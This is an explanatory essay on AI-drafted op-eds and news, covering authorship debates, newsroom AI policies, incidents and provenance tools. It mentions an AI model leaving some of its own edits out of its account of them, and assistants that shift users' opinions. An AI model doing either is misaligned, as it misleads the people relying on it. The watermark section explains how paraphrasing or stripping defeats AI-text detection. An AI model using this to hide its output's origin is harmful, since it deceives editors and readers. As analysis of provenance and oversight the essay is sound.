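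Junior staff and public relations firms have long written opinion articles for famous people, according to Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026). Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg podcast host, said that such ghostwriting had caused little controversy and that all that would matter in the long run was whether the writing was good. The Washington Post report *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) quotes him alongside several critics.

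Gigot's other main point was that the argument belonged to the person who signed it. "My name is on the piece. It's my message," Druckenmiller told NOTUS. Nobody seriously doubts that he holds these views on bonds, and the article mattered because they were his. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *If It's Good Writing, So What if They Used AI?* (2026) summarises a more general version of this argument by the writer Abi Awomosu, who thinks that whether someone used AI matters much less than whether their own perspective and critical thinking shaped the analysis.

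Fairness is another argument for allowing AI help. Druckenmiller compared AI to a calculator and said he had switched from English to economics at university for a reason. He could have afforded a ghostwriter, but most people can't. A nurse who writes awkwardly, or an engineer working in a second language, may have something valuable to say but be able to afford only an AI assistant. If newspapers banned that help while accepting articles drafted by speechwriters, they would favour contributors with money and staff.

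This is the best argument against a ban, but it does not justify secrecy, because the engineer could use an assistant and say so. Readers might then take the article less seriously, which would most hurt people without an established reputation.

The ghostwriting comparison can also support more disclosure. Tofel thinks it makes no sense to require disclosure of help from a machine but not from a human, and wants both named, as in "By Susie Smith and Claude". However, he treats opinion articles differently and thinks the Journal was mostly right. Kennedy (2026), in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, dislikes both human and AI ghostwriting and wants original writing or full transparency.

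Gigot's comparison does show that AI help is not uniquely dishonest. Whether it misleads anyone depends on what readers expect. Few people imagine that a president writes every speech alone, and many would guess that a chief executive has help. Readers are more likely to assume that a professor wrote a column without help. Leaving out a label therefore does more harm when the writer is Hausmann or Ellis than when it is a politician, even though the practice is the same.

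Gigot also doubted that disclosure would work. According to To Vima, he asked whether newspapers would have to interrogate every contributor about how they had used a chatbot. They probably would if they wanted a complete account, but an editor could just ask whether AI had written any of the sentences and print the answer. Some contributors would lie, as some presumably do about their financial interests, but newspapers can still ask about both.

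His position has critics within the Journal too. *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that some newsroom staff and the union raised concerns about the precedent.

### What good prose used to show

Some people object to unlabelled AI text because readers treat good writing as evidence of effort. Chris Roberts, who teaches journalism ethics at the University of Alabama, told NOTUS that when a writer uses AI, it is unclear how much effort and thinking went into the article. The investor Jason Calacanis said that an opinion isn't worth publishing if its author can't be bothered to write it.

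Polished prose can mislead editors. Undark's Tom Zeller Jr. recounts in the Columbia Journalism Review that the magazine received a lucid, if glib, pitch about an American programme that drafted men with low IQ scores into the Vietnam War. After much insistence, the editors got the writer on the phone. She turned out to be a young woman, perhaps a child, who said she was in Pakistan and did not know the material in her own pitch.

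Clear writing can stop being evidence of expertise when everyone uses an AI assistant. Suppose, for illustration, that an editor receives pitches from 100 strangers, 20 of whom know their subject. Without AI, 16 of those 20 write a clear pitch, and so do 8 of the other 80, so two-thirds of the clear pitches (16 of 24) come from people who know their subject. If everyone uses an assistant and 95% of both groups send clear pitches, that share falls to 19 of 95, or 20%. This is the same as the share among all 100 pitches, so the editor can no longer use clarity to judge who knows their subject.

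This matters much less for Druckenmiller, because his career is better evidence of what he knows than his prose could be. It matters most for unknown writers, who used to be able to prove themselves through their writing. They may therefore lose the most when everyone has an assistant, even though they also have the most to gain from one.

### Whose argument it is

Many writers disagree with Gigot's assumption that an author has an argument and the assistant merely expresses it. Tweney argues in a newsletter that word choice and sentence structure create meaning, and that people can understand and shape what they mean only by struggling with the words. The Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle uses AI as a sounding board and fact-checker but never to outline or write a column, because she sees such writing as "a way that humans learn together". Ingram quotes McArdle in *Using AI to write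 isn't always wrong and other heresies* and finds her position defensible.

There is experimental evidence that an assistant can influence what its user thinks. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to favour one side. Those people were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey also moved towards it.

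Druckenmiller had decades to form his opinions, so a model is unlikely to have changed them much. If an executive instead asks for "800 words on why our industry needs lighter regulation", the assistant may choose the reasons, the examples and which objections to answer. The executive might sincerely agree with all of it, but only after reading it, so "It's my message" would be true in a much weaker sense.

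Ellis falls between these cases. The 40,000 words were hers, but a newspaper column is usually under 1,000, so a summary has to leave out more than 39,000 of them. Whoever chooses what to keep largely decides what the column is about. If Ellis told Copilot which point to make, the argument was clearly hers. If she asked it what her work implied for prospective students, Copilot contributed more to the argument, even though every idea came from her.

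Human ghostwriters also shape arguments, and they may resist bad ones. Bospar, a public relations firm, describes a ghostwriter's interview with a client as close to "a polite interrogation", in which the writer objects to weak logic and discredited statistics. The firm sells this service, so it has an interest in saying so, and plenty of speechwriters surely write what they are told. Users can also ask an AI assistant to attack their argument, and current models can do this well. A more lasting difference is that a ghostwriter can later tell an editor what the client said and where a figure came from, while an assistant may have no record of the conversation unless somebody kept one.

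An editor can check whether an argument is the author's own by phoning to ask about it. An author who can explain why they chose the main example, and what would change their mind, has a good claim to the argument regardless of who wrote the sentences. Undark's call answered that question, which no AI detector could have done. A call would not show who wrote the words, so readers who care about that still need a label.

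### Whether people feel that they wrote it

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people produced postcards with varying amounts of AI help. Participants tended not to consider themselves the owners or authors of AI-generated text, but they usually did not name the AI as an author either. The title is the researchers' name for this gap.

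Participants felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. Imitating their personal style didn't change the effect. The researchers told some participants that their ghostwriter was human. These participants were more willing to accept that the text belonged to the ghostwriter, but still tended not to credit the ghostwriter, so the gap between ownership and credit was even larger. This gives Gigot's comparison some support, since people seem at least as ready to sign a human's work as a machine's. It also suggests that they know the text isn't really theirs when they sign it.

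The models in that study are now very old, and people's reputations don't depend on postcards. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2025) looked at longer texts. People either wrote short stories themselves or wrote prompts of different lengths for a model. Those who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership, apparently because they thought harder about the plot. The benefit levelled off once the prompt was about three-quarters as long as the story, by which point the model was saving them little writing.

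If the same is true of opinion articles, Hausmann should have felt that the condensed column was his, since he had written a longer version. An executive who typed one line should feel much less ownership. But someone who feels ownership of a text may not know it well.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly. In the study, 54 people wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group reported the least ownership of their essays. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The gap shrank in later sessions, when participants knew what to expect. The groups were small, and few writers can recite their own work a month later, but someone who doesn't know what their article says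 would struggle to answer for its mistakes.

None of these experiments involved people publishing opinions in a newspaper, where authors have more reason to read the text closely and more to lose by admitting they had help. Still, the results suggest that contributors' feelings of authorship are a poor basis for deciding what to disclose. Someone who supplied the idea and argued with the assistant for an hour may feel that they wrote the article, and so see nothing to tell the editor.

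## Keeping a record of where words and facts came from

A record made during the writing would be a better basis for disclosure than whether a contributor feels like the author. It would show where each part of a text came from and who or what changed it. In ordinary use of an AI assistant, that record usually ends the first time someone copies and pastes the text.

### Where the record breaks

When a writer copies a paragraph from a chat window into a document, they copy the text and perhaps the formatting, but not the request, the name of the assistant or the documents the assistant read. The pasted paragraph looks exactly like one the writer typed.

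Editing mixes the assistant's material with the reporter's. Suppose an assistant writes "The council approved the closure of three libraries" and a reporter changes it to "The council voted 7–4 to close three libraries, including the one on Mill Road". The vote count and the street came from the reporter's notebook and the rest from the assistant. Any single label for that sentence would be partly wrong, and a month later the reporter probably couldn't say which words were whose.

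Another writer's wording is even harder to notice. Alex Preston's review of *Watching Over Her* appeared in the New York Times on January 6, 2026, five months after the Guardian's. The reader who noticed the overlap told the Times in late March, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use* (2026). The Times added an editors' note linking to the Guardian review and stopped working with Preston, who had written six reviews for the paper since 2021.

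Preston told TheWrap that he had written the draft himself, while the Times said only that a tool had helped him produce the piece. Both accounts could be true, but neither establishes how much of the review the tool wrote. Comparing copies of the draft from before and after he used the tool would show this. Preston could also have compared them before filing the review to see which sentences weren't his.

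The Guardian review was so recent that the tool more likely found it on the web than reproduced it from training. If so, the tool had the page's address when it took the wording, but the draft did not include it.

### What leftover chatbot remarks reveal

Readers sometimes learn that a publication used AI only because someone pasted in the chatbot's comments along with its draft. Tobitt lists four examples from 2026. In May, a Telegraph story about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping included an offer of two more subheadings to maintain its "authoritative, broadsheet pace". The Telegraph removed the paragraph and declined to comment. In July, a Marie Claire Australia article about the film of *The Odyssey* included a remark that one phrase about a villain "lands more naturally" than another. The same month, Bristol Live published a Facebook post that ended with a chatbot's note about rewriting the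 text in a "punchy, scannable format based on our previous tasks". An April article on Space Daily began with "Now I have all the verified sources I need."

The Tribune's *Digital age embarrassment for Pakistan as newspaper prints ChatGPT note!* reports that in November 2025 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn printed a story on car sales that contained an offer to write an "even snappier" version. Dawn apologised and accepted that it had broken its own policy.

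These remarks point to very different uses of AI. The Telegraph's was about subheadings, Marie Claire's about a choice of phrase, and Bristol Live's about a complete rewrite. Space Daily's suggests that AI wrote the whole article. Marie Claire Australia's publisher, Are Media, said that the reporter had used AI to refine the wording and that its policy allowed this. Readers would probably never have known about the use of AI without the pasting mistake.

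A publishing system could easily search for phrases such as "Would you like me to" and remove them before publication. This would spare newspapers some embarrassment, but unless they also labelled the articles, readers would learn even less than they do now about which ones AI helped draft.

### Watermarks in word choice

A statistical watermark is a pattern in a model's choice of words that software can detect with the right key. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe SynthID-Text, which Google built into its Gemini assistant. It changes only the last step of generation, when software picks the next token from the probabilities that the model has computed. In a simple version with three rounds, it works like this:

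1. The software combines the previous four tokens with a secret key to produce a seed, a number that looks random but that anyone with the key can reproduce.
2. From the seed, it gives every possible next token a score of 0 or 1 for each round.
3. It draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities. A likely token may appear several times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random and keeps the one with the higher first-round score, breaking ties by chance. The second-round scores then decide between the remaining four and the third-round scores between the last two. The winner becomes the next token.

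If "close" is paired with "shut" and only "shut" has a 1, "shut" advances. After a different four tokens, the scores might favour "close". Averaged over many seeds, each word appears with the probability the model assigned it, so the watermark should not reduce the quality of the text. Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark and found no significant difference in how users rated them.

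To look for the watermark, software needs the text and the key but not the model. It recomputes the scores and averages them:

Score = (sum of the scores of all tokens in all rounds) / (number of rounds × number of tokens)

Scores for text written without the key should average about 0.5. When two different tokens are compared, there is a 3 in 4 chance that at least one has a 1, so the first-round scores of watermarked text can average up to 0.75. Comparing two copies of the same token adds no evidence, so the watermark is weak wherever the model has little choice about the next word. An assistant that only corrects the spelling of a supplied text should leave hardly any trace. The watermark is also weak in short texts.

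Copying does not affect the pattern, but editing does. Because each seed depends on the previous four tokens, changing one token can alter its own score and those of the next four. If an editor changes one token in ten at random, about 59% of the tokens (0.9⁵) keep their original scores. If the editor changes one in five, about 33% do. Adding human-written passages also dilutes the signal. *StealthInk* (2025) reports that, for a watermark carrying a short hidden message, the software recovered the message less accurately as the share of unmarked text grew.

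Paraphrasing does much more damage. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, cite the WaterPark benchmark, in which a detector recognised 99.8% of unaltered SynthID texts but only 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. After a single rewrite by ChatGPT, detection rates fell below 30% for all ten watermarking methods in the benchmark. Translation replaces almost every token, so it should destroy most of the pattern too.

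Tamim and Khan also ran their own test on three methods, including an open-source version of SynthID. They had a small, freely available model paraphrase the texts, and discarded any paraphrase that strayed too far from the original meaning. Of 59 paraphrases of SynthID texts that the detector had recognised, 58 lost the watermark, as did every paraphrase for the other two methods. But the detector had recognised only six of the 30 original SynthID texts, so the 59 paraphrases come from very few originals. Most of the other originals had scores that the detector treats as uncertain. WaterPark's 99.8% suggests that the low starting rate is due more to Tamim and Khan's set-up than to the watermark. Their paraphrasing result is easier to believe because *VOW* (2026) also found that none of the schemes it tested was reliably detectable after paraphrasing.

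*SemField* (2026) proposes putting a watermark in a text's meaning instead of its exact words, so that it might survive a complete rewrite. If this works well, it will create a new problem, because a reporter who put an AI draft entirely into their own words could still trigger the detector.

Watermarks also depend on the AI company's cooperation, and people who run open models themselves can leave them out, so the lack of a watermark is not evidence that a person wrote the text. Attackers can forge watermarks, as Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge, so finding one doesn't prove that AI wrote the text. A watermark might have revealed that Preston used AI, but not that some of the wording came from the Guardian.

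### Signed records and source labels

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching signed records to files. A record, or manifest, can include who made a file, what software they used, and what they did to it. The publisher's software computes a hash, a short code that changes if the text does, and signs the record with a private key. A reader's software can check that the signature is genuine and that the text still matches the hash. It can't check whether the record is true, so a publisher could sign a statement that a person wrote an article when AI did.

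The standard is much better established for images and video than for text. Version 2.4 defines three ways to attach a record to text, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. Software can put the record in invisible characters at the end of the text, in a marked block inside a comment or file header, or in the code of a web page. The last two methods can also link to a record stored elsewhere. Support for text must be quite new, because C2PA's implementation guidance still gives text as an example of a format that cannot hold a record, and suggests keeping the record in a separate repository.

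Encypher, which sells related services, says the invisible characters survive copy and paste. They should survive if the reader copies the end of the article and the receiving program doesn't strip unusual characters. Someone who copies three paragraphs from the middle gets no record, nor does someone who copies the visible text of a page that stores the record in its code. The characters are also easy to remove deliberately, because Encypher's own software returns a clean copy of the text when it reads the record.

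Correcting even a comma breaks the match between the text and its hash, so software can detect that the text has changed but not what changed. An editor can sign a new record after each round of changes, but for the history to be unbroken, the chat window, the word processor and the publishing system would all have to support the standard.

Source-type labels are simpler. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news, maintains a list of codes for how an item was produced. One code is for media generated by a trained AI model, and another is for a composite that includes such media. A person or program enters the code, and other software can read it and display a notice. C2PA records can use the same codes. But a single code for an article can't show which sentences AI wrote. It stays the same if a person later rewrites them all, and it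 is lost when somebody copies only the text.

### Editing histories and publishing logs

Google Docs and similar programs save earlier versions of a document. Some tools, such as Grammarly's Authorship, also record which passages the writer typed and which they pasted. These tools can produce a replay of the writing or a copy with the passages marked by origin. The history survives heavy editing because each change is added to it. But it stays in the original document when somebody copies the text elsewhere, and it is easy to misread. A pasted paragraph may come from the writer's own interview notes, and a typed one may be AI text the writer retyped.

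A log in the publishing system records who created, changed and approved each version, and when. If the newsroom's AI assistant runs inside the system, the log can also store the request, the source documents and the unedited draft. If the reporter uses an outside chatbot, the log starts when they paste in the text.

Two cases show what a good log could settle. In May 2025 the Danish newspaper Politiken published a fact box full of errors. Its correction linked the errors to a test of new AI tools based on the paper's archive, but its editor-in-chief, Amalie Kestler, said somebody had used an open AI tool instead of the paper's own fact-box tool. A good log would show which tool wrote the fact box. In September 2026 Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter for Cleveland.com, complained that the site had put her name on a story while she was on her honeymoon. She had neither written nor reviewed it. The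 site said the byline was an error and changed it to its Express Desk, which produces stories with AI. A good log would show who, or what, entered Durbin's name.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Copying | Paraphrase | Translation | Heavy editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID watermark | Survives | Detection fell from 99.8% to 49.8% in one benchmark | Probably lost, since almost every token changes | Weakens with each change |
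| C2PA record in invisible characters | Survives if the end of the text comes too | Lost in a new text | Lost in a new text | Text no longer matches its hash |
| C2PA record in a web page's code | Lost with the visible text | Lost in a new text | Lost in a new text | Text no longer matches its hash |
| IPTC label | Lost with the visible text | Lost in a new text | Lost in a new text | Stays, but may become inaccurate |
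| Editing history | Stays in the old document | Recorded if done in the document | Recorded if done in the document | Recorded |
| Publishing log | Stays with the publisher | Recorded if done in the system | Recorded if done in the system | Recorded |

Only the paraphrase figure for the watermark is a measured result; the other entries follow from how the methods work. Histories and logs are the better choice for a newsroom that wants to answer questions about its own articles, because they survive ordinary editing. They are little use to a reader who finds a paragraph on another website.

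### What the assistant can supply

A log can show that AI wrote a sentence without showing whether any source supports it. An assistant that has both the source documents and the draft can make a table linking each claim to a source passage, mark the sentences it added, and list its edits.

Of the papers that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed, 62% used in-text citations. Others listed the references separately, quoted the evidence or highlighted the relevant words. Newspapers rarely print citations, so a separate table with short quotations is probably more practical for a news draft.

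For example, suppose a reporter gives an assistant a council report and asks it to improve two sentences: "The council will cut the evening number 12 bus. This could save about £140,000 a year." The assistant returns three: "The council will withdraw the evening number 12 bus in April. The move will save £140,000 a year. Passenger numbers have fallen since 2023." It also supplies this table:

| Sentence | Who wrote it | Source passage | Changes |
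|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reporter, edited by assistant | Page 2: "withdraw the evening service on route 12 from 6 April" | "cut" became "withdraw"; added "in April" |
| 2 | Reporter, edited by assistant | Page 5: "could save about £140,000 a year" | "This could" became "The move will"; removed "about" |
| 3 | Assistant | None found | New sentence |

The new version reads smoothly, and a busy editor might well approve it. The table shows that the second sentence is missing the qualifiers "could" and "about", and that the third has no source. The reporter can restore the qualifiers and either find the passenger figures or delete the third sentence.

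Ordinary software should produce as much of this table as possible. A program that compares two versions will find every changed word, whereas a model describing its own edits may leave some out. A program can also check each quoted passage against the report, though a person still has to judge whether the passages support the claims. The table should be kept separate from the draft, because coloured marks on added sentences vanish when a writer pastes the text without formatting.

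A list like this could have helped Preston. It would have shown the Guardian's wording as additions to his draft, with the review's web address if the tool had found the review online. If the model had reproduced the wording from its training, the source column would have been blank, and someone would have had to search the web for the added sentences.

### Who can see the records

A detailed record can expose a confidential source. A claim-to-source table may link an anonymous allegation to a named person's interview, and an editing history may contain a name that the reporter typed and deleted. A hacker could steal these files, or a court could order the newspaper to hand them over. Reporters can reduce the risk by writing "Source A" in the table and keeping the name elsewhere. They also need to avoid giving the name to the assistant, because its operator may store the conversation.

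Some AI companies can learn a lot from what they store. In October 2026, OpenAI revealed that operators in Iran had used ChatGPT on articles they placed in about a dozen outlets under seven fake bylines, according to Tobitt. It also reported that they had written their prompts in Persian. This helped expose a covert campaign, but a company that can trace those articles might also be able to trace a reporter's. Dathathri and colleagues raise a similar privacy concern about identifying AI text by storing everything a model writes and searching it for matches.

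Deleting records early protects sources but also removes evidence. The Times heard about Preston's review nearly three months after publishing it, so a 30-day deletion rule would have erased any draft history before anyone asked for it. A newsroom could, for instance, keep ordinary drafts for a year and delete sensitive ones much sooner.

Managers could also use the records to police staff, since a history of when a reporter typed, paused and pasted can double as a measure of productivity. Reporters who expect this may draft in a private chatbot and paste in the result, and the newsroom's detailed record would then omit the AI use. Limiting access to cases where somebody has questioned an article would make this less likely, especially if the reporter can see the same record as the editor.

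Reporters have their own reasons to want a record. Durbin could have used one to prove that she never opened the story that carried her name. Jo Tarnawsky, whose articles Crikey removed, could have used one to show which phrases ChatGPT had suggested and which were already in her draft.

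## Newsroom rules on AI drafting and why they were broken

Publications disagree about what counts as misuse of AI. Crikey's rules allowed no AI help at all, so Tarnawsky's articles would have broken them even with a complete record of what ChatGPT did to the drafts. An outside contributor to the Wall Street Journal's opinion pages with the same record would have broken no rule. Several of the best-known failures happened at places that already had a written policy.

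### What the rules allow

Crikey announced in June 2024 that it intended to ban AI-generated news, which it called "unhuman slop". A commentary from UTS (2024), a university in Sydney, noted that most outlets had avoided this position and that many had signed deals letting AI companies train models on their articles. CityBeat, a Cincinnati newspaper, bans its reporters from using even "snippets" of AI writing and its editors from editing with AI.

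Other bans allow more uses of AI. The Austin Chronicle, a weekly in Texas, forbids its newsroom to use generative AI for stories, headlines, social media posts or newsletters. Its reporters may use AI for transcription and translation without telling readers, and the paper expects them to use it on large collections of documents. It promises to disclose any "meaningful" use, but it exempts from disclosure every example it gives of routine text work. The Guardian will add a footnote for any "significant" use, according to *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools*. Honest reporters could easily disagree about whether using an AI-suggested opening sentence is significant.

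The Associated Press is more permissive. Its guidelines, revised in July 2026, let journalists use AI for early research, translation, document summaries, headlines and story summaries, as long as a journalist reviews the output (MediaPost, *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines*, 2026). In *Standards around generative AI*, which introduced AP's first AI rules in 2023, Barrett wrote that the journalist's central role of "gathering, evaluating and ordering facts" would not change. Summarising a story involves choosing and ordering facts, so the newer rules let AI do a little of that work.

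Opinion contributors may have different rules from staff. Spiers reports in *On The Wall Street Journal's A.I.-Written Op-ed* that the New York Times's contract for its contributing opinion writers forbids them to use AI for any aspect of writing their columns. The Wall Street Journal's newsroom and editorial page have different standards, a company spokeswoman told Nover. The editorial page forbids its own staff to draft with AI but lets outside contributors do so.

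| Publication | Date | Who the rule covers | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crikey | Announced June 2024, enforced March 2026 | Staff and contributors | No AI |
| New York Times | Described in 2026 | Contributing opinion writers | No AI in any aspect of writing columns |
| Washington Post | Described in 2026 | Guest opinion writers | Writers must confirm that they did not create or "manipulate" the text with AI |
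| Financial Times | Code of January 2024, ban reported in 2026 | Staff and contributors | No AI writing |
| Austin Chronicle | September 1, 2026 | Newsroom and new contributors | No AI-written stories or headlines; a label for other "meaningful" uses; no label for transcription or translation |
| Ars Technica | 2026, after the February retraction | Reporters | No using AI to extract or summarise material that they attribute to a named source |
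| Associated Press | July 2026 | AP journalists | AI may help with headlines, summaries and research, if a journalist reviews the output |
| Wall Street Journal | August 2026 | Outside opinion contributors | AI writing allowed without a label, if the argument is the author's own |

A guide from the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) reports that most newsrooms with AI policies explicitly ban generative AI for writing and images. But most of the papers whose policies the newspaper audit looked for had no public policy, so this may not be a big change since 2024, when Crikey's ban was unusual. Bans may also apply only to journalism. CJR cites a 2025 survey in which nonprofit newsrooms named drafting grant applications as one of their most common uses of AI.

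Many policies are also vague. A review of research by CNTI (2026), a centre that studies news and technology, found that newsroom policies on new technologies tend to emphasise principles and values but rarely give practical guidance or cover how to choose and buy tools from outside companies. The Inquirer's *AI Usage Policy* (2025), for instance, calls AI "a tool that can enhance and expand our journalism", but a reporter can't tell from this whether an assistant may cut three paragraphs to one.

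The Financial Times has tried to fill this gap with working procedures. Lohn and Simon (2025) interviewed 12 of its senior managers and read internal documents for *Tricky trade-offs on a transparency spectrum*. They describe its approach to transparency as a context-dependent mix of policy, process and practice, with internal signposts showing where staff have used AI. Because Lohn works for the Financial Times and the interviews were all with managers, the study is better evidence of how the system is meant to work than of whether reporters follow it.

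### Nieman Lab's question to 24 newspapers

After Paul Gigot defended Druckenmiller's op-ed, Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, a Harvard-based site that covers journalism, asked opinion editors at 24 prominent American newspapers whether they would take the same approach. *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that none of those who replied would. The article, which an AI system drafted and people edited, does not give the number of replies. Editors who quietly accept AI-written submissions had good reason not to answer, so the editors Benton contacted may disagree more than the replies suggest.

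The editors who replied set different limits on AI use. USA Today accepts no AI help beyond basic spelling and grammar checks, while the Los Angeles Times lets outside writers use AI for research but not for text. Chris Jones of the Chicago Tribune wants "human opinions, crafted and honed by humans", which seems to exclude AI polishing. Helen Jung of the Oregonian thought it would be hard to forbid ordinary contributors to polish their writing with AI when newspapers already publish op-eds that communications staff wrote for executives and officials, but she would not accept an AI-generated draft or argument.

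They were less confident about enforcing these rules. Megan Schrader of the Denver Post said her paper runs submissions through Grammarly's detector, but she has no doubt that some AI text has still been printed. Jung has tried detectors and does not find them especially reliable. At the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, which no longer has an opinion section, a team of two used to rely on "gut".

Abu-Fadel also reports that the news site New York Focus ran 43 recent op-eds by New York politicians through Pangram, which flagged most of them as containing some AI text. In the audit's test, Pangram wrongly flagged one in 1,000 older opinion articles. Even at ten times that rate, fewer than one false flag would be expected among the 43 op-eds, so most of the flags are probably right. They don't show whether the politician or an aide used an AI assistant, or how much of the argument came from it.

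### Rules that reporters ignored

When Ars Technica retracted its story containing false quotations, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher said the site had covered the risks of AI tools for years and that "our written policy reflects those concerns", 404 Media reported. Berlingske's journalist also broke existing guidelines by using an internal AI tool for an article.

A stricter general policy might not have prevented either mistake. Edwards was ill and trying to finish a story, and his first tool had failed. Someone in that position is more likely to follow a rule about the specific step they are taking than a general warning. Ars Technica's later rule is specific enough that a reporter about to paste a source's blog post into a chatbot to get quotations can tell that it's forbidden.

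Software could support a rule like this. For example, if Berlingske's guidelines barred reporters from using the tool for published articles, the tool could have shown a notice with every answer. But Edwards was using ChatGPT, which Ars Technica does not control. A newsroom that restricts its own tools may also push reporters towards outside ones.

### A rule that the contributor never saw

Crikey announced its ban 21 months before it removed Tarnawsky's four articles. It had enough time to tell every contributor about the rule, but admitted that it never sent her its guidelines.

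Tarnawsky could not have worked out the rule from Crikey's announcement either, because it was about AI-generated news, and she said she had used ChatGPT mainly to proofread and suggest subheadings. Tobitt describes her use as part of "the editing process". A contributor who knew only that Crikey objected to machine-written slop could reasonably have thought checking spelling was fine.

Crikey's decision to remove the articles was consistent with its policy, but most of the penalty fell on the writer, who had not seen the policy. She lost four published articles, and readers learned her name and that she had broken a rule.

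Crikey could easily have sent the rule with every commission. The Austin Chronicle now requires new contributors to agree to its policy. FEPS (2026), a European think tank, applies its AI rules to publications whose authors signed their agreements after September 1, 2026, about two months after it published the rules.

### Text that no editor read

The Sun-Times printed the summer reading list without reviewing it, relying on its supplier, King Features. Kennedy, in *AI roundup*, does not really blame the newspapers' editors, because the list was part of a supplement from a respected media company. He thinks King Features should have edited it thoroughly before sending it out.

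Newspapers can fairly leave the editing of syndicated material to the supplier if the supplier does it. They buy the material partly so that they don't have to edit it, and it would be wasteful for hundreds of papers to check the same crossword. But a newspaper that skips its own edit should know what checks the supplier has made. King Features relied on its policy against AI-created content, the newspapers relied on King Features, and neither required anyone to look up the books.

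CNTI's finding that policies neglect outside tools applies to outside text as well. A rule about how staff use AI has no effect on a supplement that staff never open. In Britain, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which regulates many newspapers, assesses the published text. Steigenberger writes in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* that IPSO's code applies to all published content "whatever tools are used in its creation". The publisher therefore has to take care not to print false claims, whether they come from a reporter, a freelancer or a model.

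### Errors that reviewers missed

The Daily Beast tried having an AI assistant write "cheats", its 150-word summaries of news stories. The experiment had guardrails, but an error got past them, according to Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*. We can't tell from one error how often the assistant was wrong, and people make mistakes in summaries too. Still, a 150-word text based on an existing story should be about as easy to check as anything a newsroom publishes.

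In October 2025, Cleveland.com's editor, Chris Quinn, advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" to turn reporters' material into articles with a chatbot and then fact-check them. Quinn hired Joshua Newman for the role in January, according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). Someone whose main task is checking should be more alert than an editor who checks drafts between other jobs. But Newman was not at the council meeting or the crime scene, so he can catch only errors that conflict with the notes he receives.

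Even reviewers who know the material can miss errors. The Sacramento Bee reporters who checked the AI rewrite of their own story about Eric Swalwell missed the sentence that mixed up his accusers.

Psychologists have studied why people miss machines' mistakes, though mostly outside journalism. In the 1990s Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to flag and sometimes followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it, a pattern researchers call automation bias.

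People also miss more errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a particular kind of object. People missed about 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Reading a news summary is different from watching dials or searching images, so these results can't predict an editor's error rate. But an editor who reviews AI drafts is also looking for rare mistakes by a usually reliable machine. If one summary in 50 contained an error, an editor who approved every summary unread would be right 98% of the time and might go weeks without a complaint. Checking each summary carefully would take much longer and bring the editor almost the same feedback.

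The order of reading may also matter. A reporter writing a summary reads the source first, while a reviewer usually reads the AI summary first and already has a plausible version of the story in mind if they then open the source. This would make a missing qualification harder to notice than a wrong name, because the reviewer can check the name against the source, but nothing in the draft prompts them to look for what the assistant left out.

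Reviewers miss some errors that they could catch without checking a source. The last paragraph of Abu-Fadel's article quotes a person named Fleischer, whom the article never introduces. A note below it says that editors carefully edit such AI-drafted posts. The slip is harmless, and a person could have made it, but anyone who read the whole article should have wondered who Fleischer was.

### Retractions, dismissals and notes

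Publications usually enforce their rules after an outsider complains. Ars Technica replaced its story with an editor's note two days after publishing it and later fired the reporter, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. Berlingske suspended its journalist, commissioned an outside review and then let them return. Both cases involved invented quotations, so the different outcomes show how much discretion editors have even over serious errors.

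Newsrooms have responded differently to undisclosed AI help with accurate articles. According to the AI Incident Database, the Sydney Morning Herald and its sister paper The Age retracted an article by Cath Ellis because it did not meet their standards on AI use, although she said she had used Copilot to structure her own notes. The Financial Times, whose *FT Editorial Code of Practice* (2024) covers contributors as well as staff, kept Hausmann's column online and added a note.

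Adding a note seems the better remedy when nobody has found a false statement. It tells readers what they weren't told before and lets them judge the argument themselves, whereas removal leaves them without the article or much explanation. Removal makes more sense when the quotations are false or the publisher can't establish who wrote the text. The Washington Sun removed some articles that had improperly used AI and updated others. It replaced at least one entirely with an editor's note, according to Editor and Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI*.

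### Asking contributors to declare

Several publications now ask outside writers about AI use before publishing their work. The Washington Post requires guest writers to confirm that their submission was "not created or manipulated" with AI. In August 2026 it published a column by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, about universities' fight against AI cheating. Albergotti reported that Pangram labelled the column 100% AI-written.

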